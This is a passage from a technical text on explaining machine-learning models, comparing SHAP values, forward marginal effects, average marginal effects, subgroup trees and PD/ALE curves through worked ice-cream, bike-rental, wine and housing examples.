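| Event first | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

Sunshine's Shapley value is 4 boxes and the event's is 3, and they add up to the FME. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that such a Shapley value equals the feature's main effect plus an equal share of each of its interactions. Here the interaction is 2 boxes, so each feature gets 1 box on top of its main effect, which makes 3 + 1 for sunshine and 2 + 1 for the event.

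(They match the differences between the ordinary SHAP values only by coincidence. The average day happens to have half an hour more sunshine and half an event more than day B, and the two half-units have the same influence on the result.)

Reversing the step changes only the signs of the shares. If the seller started from (2, 1) and moved back to (1, 0), they would be −4 and −3. The main effects also change in size. Removing an hour of sun at (2, 1) lowers the prediction by 5 boxes, while adding an hour to day B raises it by only 3.

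Merrick and Taly prove that ordinary SHAP values with marginal averaging are averages of these single-reference values. For day C, which is the same point as (2, 1), the four comparisons are:

| Reference day | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 6 | 4 | 0 | −7 | 0.75 |
| Events | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

Sunshine matters a lot in three of the four comparisons for day C, but its average contribution is small because day C was sunnier than A and B and duller than D. Merrick and Taly found the same pattern in a boosted-tree model of hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average contribution of only 3, yet it had the largest contribution of the five features in over 60% of the comparisons. With 100 randomly chosen references, the hour's average contribution was estimated at −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to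 15. Using a single reference chosen in advance avoids this sampling error.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a good single reference can be hard to find, and that even setting every feature to zero may be arbitrary. When the question is about a change, the starting observation is the reference, so this difficulty disappears. Features that don't change get a share of zero, so dividing the change in the prediction among k changed features takes 2^k predictions, even if the model has hundreds of other features. For a refused loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a similar reference, which keeps the applicant's own values for everything the applicant can't change.

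Shapley values can therefore explain changes as well as gaps, if the analyst chooses the reference for that purpose. SHAP is usually described as a method for levels or gaps because of the background data analysts normally use. The seller still has to specify the step, as with an FME. The FME is simpler if the seller only needs the total change, but Shapley values are useful for finding how much each feature contributed to that change.

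Splitting interactions equally is a reasonable convention. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference to the observation. It averages each feature's slope along that line and multiplies the average by the feature's step. For the seller's step, this also gives 4 and 3. But for the cube of x1 + x2 and a step from (0, 0) to (5, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, in proportion to their steps, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to choose one over the other. Integrated Gradients needs slopes, so it can't be used for decision trees.

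### Joint effects in the bike-rental forest

Löwe and colleagues also computed joint FMEs for their bike-rental forest, leaving out the days that failed the range check.

| Change | Average effect on predicted rentals | Days left out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C warmer | 307 | 48 |
| Humidity 10 percentage points lower | 108 | 1 |
| Both | 414 | 49 |
| Both, and wind speed 5 mph lower | 538 | 117 |

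The separate effects of temperature and humidity add up to 415 rentals, almost the same as their joint effect of 414. Löwe and colleagues take this to mean that the two changes don't interact on average. They could still interact on individual days. If the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 300 rentals on half of the days and fell short of it by 300 on the other half, these differences would cancel out in the average.

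A simulation by Scholbeck and colleagues contains an interaction that cancels in this way. Its outcome includes the term 10·sin(π·x1·x2), where x1 and x2 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the true function, increasing both features from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the outcome by about 0.3 more than the two separate effects combined. Increasing both from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by about 0.7 more than the separate effects do. The interaction averages only about 0.001 over all starting points from which a step of 0.1 stays in range, so an analyst who compared just the averages would miss it.

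One can check the bike forest by calculating the interaction for each day, as the joint FME minus the two single FMEs, and seeing how much the results vary. This takes four predictions per day, fewer than 3,000 in total. The joint effects varied a lot between days, but that doesn't prove that temperature and humidity interact, because curved effects or interactions with other features could also cause this variation.

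Summary measures of interaction square the effects before averaging them, so positive and negative effects don't cancel. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues describe one such measure, the H-statistic, which estimates the share of variation in a model's predictions that comes from a feature's interactions. For sunshine in the ice-cream model it is only about 0.7%, even though the interaction accounts for two of the seven boxes in the joint step. The statistic covers the four observed days, whose predictions differ mainly because of the main effects, so a low value doesn't mean that the interaction is negligible for a particular step.

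Lowering the wind speed as well appears to raise the joint effect from 414 rentals to 538, but the two averages cover different days. The three-feature step leaves out 68 more days than the two-feature step, so part of the 124-rental difference may come from the change of days. Calculating both effects for the same 614 days would isolate the contribution of the wind.

### Half of a joint step

The NLM also works for joint steps, but only along one path. It assumes that all the features change in proportion, so that halfway through the step each has completed half of its own change. For the seller's step, the path and its prediction are

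(x1, x2) = (1 + t, t)

f(t) = (1 + t)² + 2·(1 + t)·t = 1 + 4t + 3t².

The straight line is 1 + 7t. The prediction's squared distance from this line integrates to 0.3, and its squared distance from the mean prediction of 4 integrates to 4.13, so the NLM is 1 − 0.3/4.13, or about 0.93.

This high score only supports scaling both changes by the same fraction. Half an hour of sun and half an event would add 2.75 boxes, fairly close to half of 7, but no day can have half an event. The seller could see an extra hour of sun without an event, which adds 3 boxes, or an event without the extra hour, which adds 2. The NLM describes neither, because it assumes that the features change proportionally, which Löwe and colleagues list among the method's limitations. A switch between categories has no halfway point, so it can't be part of an NLM.

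A joint step can also appear linear because the features' curved effects cancel. For example, if the prediction function is x1 + x1² − x2² and both features rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, the squared terms cancel and the prediction rises linearly, so the NLM is exactly 1. But raising x1 alone from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.75 to the prediction, which is less than half of the 2 added by raising it to 1. An analyst who expects the features to change at different rates should compute the prediction for the specific combination of values.

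The NLM is still a single score when too many features change to plot the prediction surface. In the random forest for the bike data, the average NLM for the change in temperature and humidity was 0.36, so for many days, making half of each change would not produce half of the effect. In their white wine data, Scholbeck and colleagues raised pH by 0.3, alcohol by one percentage point and potassium sulphate by 0.5 grams per cubic decimetre. The average effect was negligible, but the individual effects formed several clusters, and for most wines the prediction changed in a clearly non-linear way along the step. The sulphate step is more than half of the observed range, which runs from 0.22 to 1.08, so a wine that starts above 0.58 would end up outside that range. Long steps are also more likely to cross a bend in the prediction function.

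### Steps that follow the data

When features are correlated, changing them together can be more realistic than changing one. The seller's joint step goes from day B to the values of day C, and both days are in the data. The two single steps end at (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are not in the data. With a flexible model trained on these days, the total of 7 boxes would depend only on the two observed combinations, but splitting it into 3, 2 and 2, or into Shapley values of 4 and 3, would require extrapolating to the two missing ones. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that mixing a reference with an observation can create unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with some pixels replaced by black ones.

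The joint FME equals the rise in the M-plot for sunshine between one and two hours, but it isn't interpreted as the effect of sunshine alone.

Löwe and colleagues note that in the bike rental data, a change in humidity is likely to come with a change in temperature. To choose a realistic joint step, an analyst could look up how humidity differs between days about 5 °C apart in the same season, or replace each day's values with those of a similar, warmer day in the data. The result describes the effect of warmer days as they usually occur, not of temperature with humidity held fixed. Two changes chosen separately aren't based on how the features vary together, even if the combined step passes the range check.

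## Averaging effects over many observations

One more hour of sunshine adds 1, 3, 7 and 9 boxes to the predictions for days A, B, C and D. If the seller wants a single number for all four days, she can take the mean of these effects, 5 boxes, which is called the average marginal effect (AME). Like a coefficient in a linear model, the AME summarises the effect of a feature over the whole data set, but none of the four days has an effect of 5.

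### Effects averaged, and effects at an average

For a step hS in a set of features S, the AME is

AME = (1/n)·Σ [f(xi,S + hS, xi,−S) − f(xi)],

where the sum runs over all n observations. An analyst can also average the slopes, which gives 4 boxes per hour for the seller's days.

The marginal effect at the means (MEM) is a single effect computed after averaging the features, and those averages may not match any real observation. The marginal effect at representative values (MER) is computed from starting values that the analyst chooses. A conditional average marginal effect (cAME) is the mean of the effects within a subgroup.

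| Quantity for one more hour of sunshine | Calculation | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AME | (1 + 3 + 7 + 9)/4 | 5 |
| MEM, from 1.5 hours and half an event | 8.75 − 3.75 | 5 |
| MER, from no sunshine and one event | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| cAME, days without an event | (1 + 3)/2 | 2 |
| cAME, days with an event | (7 + 9)/2 | 8 |

The AME and the MEM agree here because the effect of an extra hour, 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1, is linear in the features. In a logistic regression they can differ widely. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1, and two people have log-odds of −3 and 3. One more unit raises their probabilities by 7.2 and 2.9 percentage points, so the AME is about 5 points. At their average log-odds of 0, one more unit adds 23 points, which is the MEM.

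Feltham reports that researchers increasingly prefer the AME because the average point may be unrepresentative, as in the seller example, where the average point has half an event. The MEM takes less computation, since it needs one effect instead of n, and Feltham thinks slow software has encouraged people to use it.

An MER can also fix some features and leave the others as observed. If the seller sets events to zero on all four days, an extra hour adds 4 boxes on average, and if every day has one event, it adds 6. This difference of 2 boxes comes from the interaction alone. The two subgroup means differ by more, 6 boxes, because the days with an event were also sunnier. Subgroup means describe the days as they occurred. Fixing events isolates their influence but requires combinations of feature values that are missing from the data.

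(The vocabulary is confusing here too. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, use that term for the way a treatment's causal effect varies with another variable. A cAME makes no causal claim.)

### Which observations enter the average

An extra hour of sunshine would bring day D to four hours, which is beyond the observed range. If the seller leaves day D out for that reason, the AME falls from 5 to 11/3, or about 3.67 boxes, even though the model hasn't changed, because the average now covers only the other three days.

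This makes averages for different steps hard to compare. A two-hour step takes both C and D out of range and adds 4 boxes on day A and 8 on day B, an average of 6. The second hour of sunshine has a larger effect than the first on every day, but the averages suggest the opposite because 6 is less than twice 3.67. The average rises so little only because day C has dropped out. As with the joint steps in the bike data, a fair comparison needs the same days for every step.

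For switches between categories, the average effect also depends on which observations are included. Under Scholbeck and colleagues' definition, an observation already in the target category has an effect of zero, but the fmeffects package leaves such observations out of the average. In the bike-rental data, switching the 710 dry days to rainy lowers predicted rentals by 803 on average. Including the 21 rainy days as zeros would change this only to about 780. But switching the 21 holidays to ordinary days raises predicted rentals by 196 on average, and including the other 710 days would reduce this to less than 6. The opposite switch, from ordinary days to holidays, lowers predicted rentals by 133 on average. The two effects differ in size because they are averaged over different days.

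The AME also depends on how common each kind of observation is. Half of the seller's four days had an event. If only a fifth of the days in a year have one, weighting the subgroup means by these shares gives an AME of 0.8·2 + 0.2·8 = 3.2 boxes. Feltham's software accepts such weights, which survey researchers use to make a sample represent a population.

### The difference from a PD curve

The PD curve rises by 4 boxes from one hour of sunshine to two. This is one box less than the AME because PD starts every day at one hour instead of at that day's actual amount of sunshine.

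The two agree if the prediction is linear in the altered features once the other features are fixed. Suppose that

f(xS, x−S) = a(x−S) + b(x−S)·xS,

where a and b can depend on the other features in any way. (If several features change, b contains one slope for each, and the product is the sum of slope times value.) For observation i, the step adds b(xi,−S)·hS to the prediction. The starting value cancels, so

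AME = (1/n)·Σ b(xi,−S)·hS.

The PD curve starts every observation at a common value v, which also cancels:

PD(v + hS) − PD(v) = (1/n)·Σ [b(xi,−S)·(v + hS) − b(xi,−S)·v] = (1/n)·Σ b(xi,−S)·hS.

Scholbeck and colleagues state this result as a theorem. (Their printed proof assumes that the prediction after the step is the same for every starting value, which would make the function constant, but the theorem itself is correct.)

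The condition allows interactions with features that stay fixed. For example, the ice-cream function is linear in events, so either method gives an effect of 3 boxes for one more event, although the effect ranges from 0 to 6. A product of two features that change together breaks the condition, even if the prediction is linear in each feature separately.

### Opposite effects in wine and bicycle data

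In the lemonade model, the opposite effects of sunshine cancel out, so the AME is zero and the PD curve is flat. The two methods can therefore agree even when neither describes individual days well.

This happens in the white-wine data, where the AME of raising pH is about zero although the cAMEs are +0.12 for the weaker wines and −0.39 for the stronger ones. For these effects to cancel, there must be roughly three weaker wines for every stronger one. Goldstein and colleagues had to guess that alcohol was the feature to colour their ICE curves by, whereas the algorithm that Scholbeck and colleagues used selected it automatically.

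In the random forest model of bike rentals, a 5 °C increase in temperature raises predicted rentals by 307 on average. Löwe and colleagues set the number of subgroups to two, and their method split the days at about 16 °C. The same increase adds an average of 728 rentals on cooler days and removes 196 on warmer days. The standard deviation of the effects is 611 across all days, 437 on cooler days and 355 on warmer days. Based on these figures, the split explains about 57% of the variance in the effects. The subgroup means are far more informative than the overall mean, but the effect is probably still positive on many warmer days, because the standard deviation of 355 is large relative to the mean of −196.

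The wine and bike splits have different causes. In the wine data, alcohol changes the effect of pH, which is an interaction. In the bike data, the algorithm split by temperature, the same feature that the step changes, so the main cause may be that rentals rise with temperature and then fall. A PD curve can show this bend without subgroups. A simulation by Scholbeck and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added a second feature to their half-straight, half-wavy function, the algorithm split only by the first. When they multiplied the function by the second feature instead, the algorithm split by both.

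An AME works well when effects hardly vary. In another simulation, the outcome included the terms 10·x4 + 5·x5, so a step of 0.1 should add 1 for x4 and 0.5 for x5. The AMEs of a trained support vector machine were 0.92 and 0.46. For a feature that had no influence on the outcome, the AME was about zero.

The spread of the effects shows which kind of case applies. In the package's summary for the bike forest, the AME is 58 rentals for one more degree, with a standard deviation of 165, and the middle half of the effects runs from −20 to 108. Löwe and colleagues recommend looking for subgroups when the spread is this large compared with the average.

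### Finding subgroups with a decision tree

The algorithm in both examples is a decision tree whose outcome is each observation's effect and whose inputs are the original features. The usual kind of tree grows as follows:

1. For every feature and every possible split point, divide the observations into two groups.
2. Add up the squared distances between the effects and the mean of their own group.
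3. Keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Repeat the search within each group, and stop when the groups become too small or another split would gain too little.

For the seller, the squared distances from the overall mean of 5 add up to 40. Splitting off day A or day D alone reduces the total to 18.7, and separating A and B from C and D reduces it to 4.

But the seller can't tell how to label these two groups, because "no event" and "less than 1.5 hours of sunshine" describe the same days. Suppose a new day has one hour of sunshine and an event. The seller would predict an effect of 8 boxes using the first label and 2 using the second, while the model's effect is 5. Correlated features cause the same problem in larger data sets, where a tree's choice between two almost equally good splits may depend on a few observations.

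Another reason trees are unstable is that every later split depends on the earlier ones, so a small change in the data that alters the first split can change the whole tree. Löwe and colleagues list this instability among the limitations of cAMEs. Scholbeck and colleagues use conditional inference trees, which split only where a statistical test finds a significant association between a feature and the effects. Averaging many trees would be more stable but would not give a single set of groups that a person can read.

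An analyst can check stability by regrowing the tree on random subsets of the data and comparing the groups it produces, since trees that look different can produce the same groups. The wine split passed this check every time, but the researchers asked for only one split, so deeper trees may not be stable. The check also does not show whether another model trained on the same wines would have the same subgroups.

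### Regional PD, ALE and SHAP curves

Curves can also be averaged within subgroups. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues developed a method for this called GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects). It grows a tree like the one above, but compares whole curves or sets of local effects instead of single numbers. For feature j and a region of the data, it computes

Rj = Σv Σi [hj(v, xi,−j) − mean of hj at v]²,

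where v runs over a grid of feature values, i runs over the observations in the region, and hj is the local effect. GADGET tries every split and keeps the one with the smallest sum of these scores over both regions and all the features of interest.

The local effect depends on the method:

- For PD, it is the height of an ICE curve after subtracting that curve's own mean.
- For ALE, it is the local change within an interval.
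- For SHAP dependence plots, it is the SHAP value, which GADGET compares with a smooth curve fitted through the points.

These choices ensure that only interactions contribute to the score. In the ice-cream model, the centred ICE heights for sunshine are −3.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 5.5 without an event and −6.5, −3.5, 1.5 and 8.5 with one. The score for all four days is 20. Splitting by events reduces it to zero, because the curves within each region are identical. A tree grown on the FMEs could keep splitting, because another hour of sunshine still adds 1 box on day A and 3 on day B. Further GADGET splits are unnecessary, because the regional curve already shows how the effect grows with sunshine.

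Herbinger, Wright and colleagues tested GADGET on 500 simulated observations in which x1 had a slope of 3 where x3 was positive and −3 elsewhere. A neural network's global PD curve for x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the data at x3 = −0.003, close to the true boundary at 0, and removed about 99% of the variation due to interactions. The regional PD curves showed the two opposite slopes. Regional SHAP curves were half as steep, because SHAP divides an interaction between the features involved. Recalculating the SHAP values within each region removes this difference but takes more computation.

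Correlated features make the correct split harder to find. In 30 repetitions of a version of this test with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x3, ALE led to the correct first split every time, SHAP in 97% of the repetitions and PD in 70%. At correlations up to 0.7, all three always led to the correct split. PD probably failed because it extrapolates, comparing the network's predictions for feature combinations that hardly occur in the data.

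*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) nevertheless defends PD for finding regions, because even biased curves will vary when a real interaction is present. This is a good reason to use PD to detect an interaction, but a weaker reason to use it to choose where to split, and the choice of split is what went wrong in 30% of the repetitions.

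Curves can also vary without a real interaction, because the model has fitted noise. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues therefore suggest a check before running GADGET. They repeatedly shuffle the outcomes among the observations, retrain the model, and compute each feature's score. A feature passes only if its real score is higher than 95% of its shuffled scores. In a simulation where only x1 and x2 interacted, GADGET without this check also split by x3, which was correlated with x2, and sometimes by an irrelevant fourth feature. With the check, it split only by x1 and x2.

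### Intervals from the spread of effects

A seller who treats the four days as a sample of all possible days may want to know how precise the average is. Scholbeck and colleagues give a confidence interval for a subgroup of n observations:

cAME ± t·SD/√n,

where SD is the standard deviation of the effects and t is about 2 for a 95% interval in a large group. For the 683 bike days that stay in range, the standard error is 611/√683, or about 23 rentals, so the interval runs from about 261 to 353. This assumes that the days are independent, which is doubtful for consecutive days.

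The formula treats the trained model as fixed and measures only how much the average would vary with other observations. In the rent model, for example, the effect is 12 for every flat, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval runs from 12 to 12. But the coefficient of 12 was estimated from a limited number of flats, and training on other flats would have produced a different coefficient.

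The intervals for subgroups are also likely to be too narrow, because the tree splits the data so that effects within each subgroup are similar. An analyst can avoid this by growing the tree on one half of the data and computing the averages and intervals on the other half.

Classical software has the opposite emphasis. Feltham describes the delta method, which approximates the variance of an AME as

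gᵀ·Σ·g,

where Σ is here the matrix of variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients, and g contains the rate at which the AME changes with each coefficient. For a unit step in the rent model, this gives the ordinary standard error of the coefficient. It accounts for error in fitting the model, but a random forest has no such matrix.

### Standard errors for PD slopes

For other models, one can use the bootstrap, which refits the model many times. Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024) apply it to the slope of the PD curve in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They draw a new sample of rows from the data with replacement, retrain the model, and compute the curve and its slope. The spread of the slopes over many such samples gives a standard error.

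The slope of a PD curve is the average slope of the ICE curves at the same feature value, because averaging and taking slopes can be done in either order. At one hour of sunshine, the ICE slopes are 2, 2, 4 and 4 boxes per hour, so the PD slope is 3. If we instead take each day's slope at that day's actual amount of sunshine, the average is 4.

Cook and colleagues prove that the PD slope of a linear model equals the regression coefficient, and they confirm it with 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. One more square foot adds 0.000235 to the logarithm of the price, or about 2.4% per 100 square feet. The usual regression formula gives a standard error of 0.00000945, and the bootstrap gives 0.00000928. An additional fireplace adds 0.061 to the logarithm of the price, with standard errors of 0.0060 and 0.0064.

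For a support vector machine, the result is a curve of slopes with a band around it. The premium for another 100 square feet rises to about 2.5% for a house of 2,000 square feet and falls to almost nothing above 5,000. An additional year of age lowers the price of a new house by about 0.4% but makes no difference at around 80 years. For lots larger than about 15,000 square feet, the model's estimated effect of more land is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A table of regression coefficients would show these changes in slope only if someone had built them into the model beforehand.

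The method works less well for random forests and boosted trees because their curves jump, so the slopes swing between zero and large values. Computing the slope between points further apart smooths it but makes it less precise. Cook and colleagues recommend showing the PD curve itself for such models. They also caution that interactions need careful interpretation. In the lemonade model, the PD slope is zero, and with enough data the bootstrap would put a narrow interval around it. The interval would be correct for the average, but the seller could easily take it as strong evidence that sunshine doesn't matter.

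### Sources of error in PD and ALE

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate the error of an estimated PD or ALE curve into four parts, measured against the curve of the true relationship:

- Model bias is the error that remains when one averages over many models of the same type, each trained on new data.
- Model variance is the variation between those models.
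- Estimation bias is a systematic error in computing the curve from a finite data set, for example because ALE uses intervals of a certain width.
- Estimation variance comes from the particular observations over which the curve is averaged.

The estimation variance of PD at a value v is the variance of the ICE heights at v divided by the number of observations, n. If the curves are centred, only interactions contribute to this variance. ALE averages within intervals, so its estimation variance depends on the number of observations in each interval and is roughly proportional to K/n for K intervals.

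An interval computed from the spread of effects covers only the estimation variance, which can be a small part of the total. Heiß and colleagues measured this using boosted trees trained on 1,250 simulated observations. For the PD curve of a feature with an interaction, estimation variance made up less than 4% of the total variance, both for a well-tuned model and for one deliberately overfitted, and nearly all the rest came from training. For ALE, it made up about a third of the total in the tuned model and more than half in the overfitted one. These figures are for curves, not AMEs, but an AME is also an average of a trained model's predictions, so a narrow interval around it could be misleading for the same reason.

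The study also compares computing effects on the training data with computing them on data the model hasn't seen. Using unseen data should in theory reduce bias, but a held-out fifth of the observations provides fewer to average over. For the overfitted boosted trees, the variance of one ALE curve was 0.10 with the training data and 0.53 with the held-out fifth. The extra bias from using training data was negligible throughout the simulations. Heiß and colleagues therefore consider training data safe and often preferable, though they tested only two types of model and few features.

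They also recommend cross-validation, especially for models that may overfit. The analyst trains five models, each on a different four fifths of the data, computes each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves. This uses every observation and evens out differences between the models. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses this method with random forests and summarises each ALE curve by its rise from the feature's 10th to its 90th percentile.

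Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap removes model bias, since every refitted model can make the same mistake. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, two features had a correlation of 0.9. Bias accounted for about 96% of the mean squared error of one PD curve, computed on held-out data for the tuned boosted trees. A bootstrap interval around that curve could have been narrow and still have missed the true curve. For the same feature, the ALE curve had a mean squared error of 0.05 against the true ALE curve, compared with 0.30 for PD.

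## Tests of how well the methods answer different questions

On day B, sunshine has a SHAP value of −3.25, yet one more hour of it raises the model's prediction by 3 boxes. Both numbers are correct, because the SHAP value compares day B's single hour of sun with the usual weather, while the forward marginal effect (FME) compares day B with the same day plus one more hour of sun. The seller would be wrong only to conclude from the minus sign that more sun lowers sales. Researchers have tested how often such conclusions are wrong, and they have also found a task on which SHAP performs best.

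### Two models with the same SHAP value

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP values alone can't reliably reveal how a model behaves near an observation. Their theorem covers every method that gives each feature a score and has two properties:

- The method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the observation's prediction and the average prediction for the background data.
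- The method is linear if, whenever f is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal averaging have both properties. SHAP with conditional averaging can violate the second, because it gives credit to correlated features that the model doesn't use. If a model uses only one feature, the two properties require that feature's score to be the prediction minus the average prediction.

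Suppose the seller tries three other models that use only sunshine. The table shows their predictions in boxes.

| Model | 0 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | Average | SHAP value of sunshine, day B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 4.25 | −3.25 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4.25 | −3.25 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three models predict one box for day B. Another hour of sun adds a box in the first model and removes one in the second, but day B's SHAP value is the same in both because their average predictions are the same. The third model matches the first up to two hours of sun. Its SHAP value for day B is zero only because it predicts far fewer boxes for a day with three hours. You could give day B any SHAP value by changing that one prediction, without changing the model near day B.

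The proof uses the same construction and assumes that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the observation with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't.

Now suppose that someone uses a rule based on the scores to decide whether a model rises or falls near an observation. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model, and its sensitivity is the lowest for any falling model. The theorem states that

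specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already achieves equality. In the seller's example, a rule that returns "rising" with probability q when given −3.25 is right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the second.

These are worst cases, so although the theorem rules out a guarantee, the methods may still work for the models people usually train. But errors can also be common on average, even for very simple models. One example is f(x) = a·x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1. If the background data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75, the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the SHAP value is positive only when a is above 4, so their signs disagree for about 31% of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the rate of disagreement is between 25% and 50% for a family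 of similar polynomials.

The slope itself provably gives the right answer if the neighbourhood is small enough. SHAP can fail however small the neighbourhood is, because the SHAP value still depends on predictions far away.

### Experiments on eight datasets

To see whether this matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. The networks for each dataset differed only in their random starting values. The researchers explained the predictions for 20 test examples. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, with the feature's value spaced evenly from 10% of its range below the original to 10% above. They used the predictions for these copies to determine the correct answers to two questions.

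The first question was whether raising the feature gives a higher average prediction than lowering it. The researchers' rule was to answer yes if the feature's score was above a threshold. The second question was whether the prediction is sensitive to the feature at all, and here the rule used the score's absolute value. The researchers tried 40 thresholds and plotted the share of correct "yes" answers against the share of false ones as ROC curves, on which guessing produces a diagonal line.

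The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over randomly altered copies of an example) sometimes did much better than guessing, but often didn't. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at the example was still a fair guide to their behaviour some distance away. The results were similar for neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

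SHAP has trouble with the first question even when the model is linear, because the SHAP value is then the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. A rule that uses only the sign of the SHAP value gets the direction wrong for every observation below the mean. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the score can't have the wrong sign. A user who knew which side of the mean each value was on could correct the SHAP signs for a nearly linear model, but the rules in the experiment didn't use this information.

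Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. This can take many evaluations if the question concerns a whole neighbourhood. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a limit on how fast the prediction can change, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time. A question about a single step takes only two predictions, the ones used to compute an FME.

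Other methods share this weakness with SHAP. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who knows the type of model and its prediction for one observation, and then receives an explanation. The explanation counts as informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for a random sample of other observations. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Slopes are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative when the slope and curvature have known limits.

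The same reasoning applies to the FME. Users can't infer anything about other points from its two predictions unless they know that the function can't bend too sharply. Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful for all observations only if the model is simple.

### Errors about the model and errors about the data

Someone can read an explanation of a model correctly and still be wrong about the world, because the model may be wrong. Ragodos and colleagues checked how often business research used such explanations to draw conclusions about the data. Among more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME, they identified 150 that used one of them to explain a model. They judged that 42% of the 150 drew conclusions about the data from those explanations, and that another 15% used ambiguous wording. About three quarters of the clear cases had appeared in leading journals.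 The papers typically claimed that a feature had a positive or negative impact on the outcome, that one feature mattered more than another, or that a few particular features mattered most. One recommended a machine learning model combined with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the usual method of linear regression.

Their simulation of loan approvals contains both kinds of error. They trained a neural network on simulated applicants and computed SHAP values for one of them, called John, who has no late payments. Late payments lower the chance of approval in the simulation, yet this feature has John's largest positive SHAP value. The linear formula explains why, since John has far fewer late payments than average and a negative coefficient times a negative distance gives a positive number. The positive value does not mean that late payments raise the model's predicted chance of approval.

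The SHAP value for John's marriage is negative, although marriage raises the chance of approval in the simulation. Distance from the mean can't explain the sign, because the feature is 1 for married people and 0 for others, which puts John above the mean. The network probably learned a relationship that differs from the true one. If so, a user who read the SHAP value correctly would still be wrong about the data, and an FME computed from the same network would have the same problem.

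Ragodos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 simulated datasets with between 3 and 100 features. Conditions were close to ideal, with independent features, a linear true rule without noise, and trained models that classified between 82% and 99% of the test cases correctly. But for datasets with more than 20 features, SHAP values on average had the same sign as the true coefficient less than half the time. LIME's sign matched about half the time.

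For SHAP, this is roughly what the linear formula predicts. A SHAP value has the right sign only when the feature is above its mean, which was true for half of the observations because the simulated features were normally distributed. SHAP would therefore have scored about 50% even if the trained model had matched the true rule perfectly. The average may have been slightly lower because about one coefficient in 21 was zero, and the researchers counted such a feature as correct only if its SHAP value was close to zero. LIME estimates slopes, so the formula doesn't explain its low score. LIME's errors must come from the fitted lines or the trained models.

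In the loan simulation, dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean raised the average rank correlation between the explanations and the true effects from about zero to about 0.6. The signs became more accurate for most features, but less accurate for marriage and having a cosigner, which are correlated with each other.

The rest of the error depended partly on the model. Ragodos and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one. Explanations of a network with an AUC of 0.99 were closer to the truth than those of a network with an AUC of 0.60, but some signs were still wrong. Making the features independent also helped, as did replacing a network of 100 hidden units with one that had only two and predicted almost as well. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, so high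 accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the features as the real process does.

For LIME, the researchers recommend a very wide kernel and 10,000 artificial observations instead of the usual 1,000. These settings suit their simulation because its true effects are linear. They conclude that explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses about the data, which researchers then have to test by other means.

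### Replies in defence of SHAP

One reply is that these tests evaluate SHAP on a question it doesn't address. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* describes SHAP as explaining a prediction by comparing it with the background data, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change to get a different prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues partly agree. They attribute SHAP's poor results to the requirement that its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which has little to do with how the model behaves near the observation.

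This defends the definition of SHAP but not the way people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials. In it, Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patients' survival. Yet the third sunshine model has a SHAP value of zero on day B, even though another hour of sun doubles its prediction.

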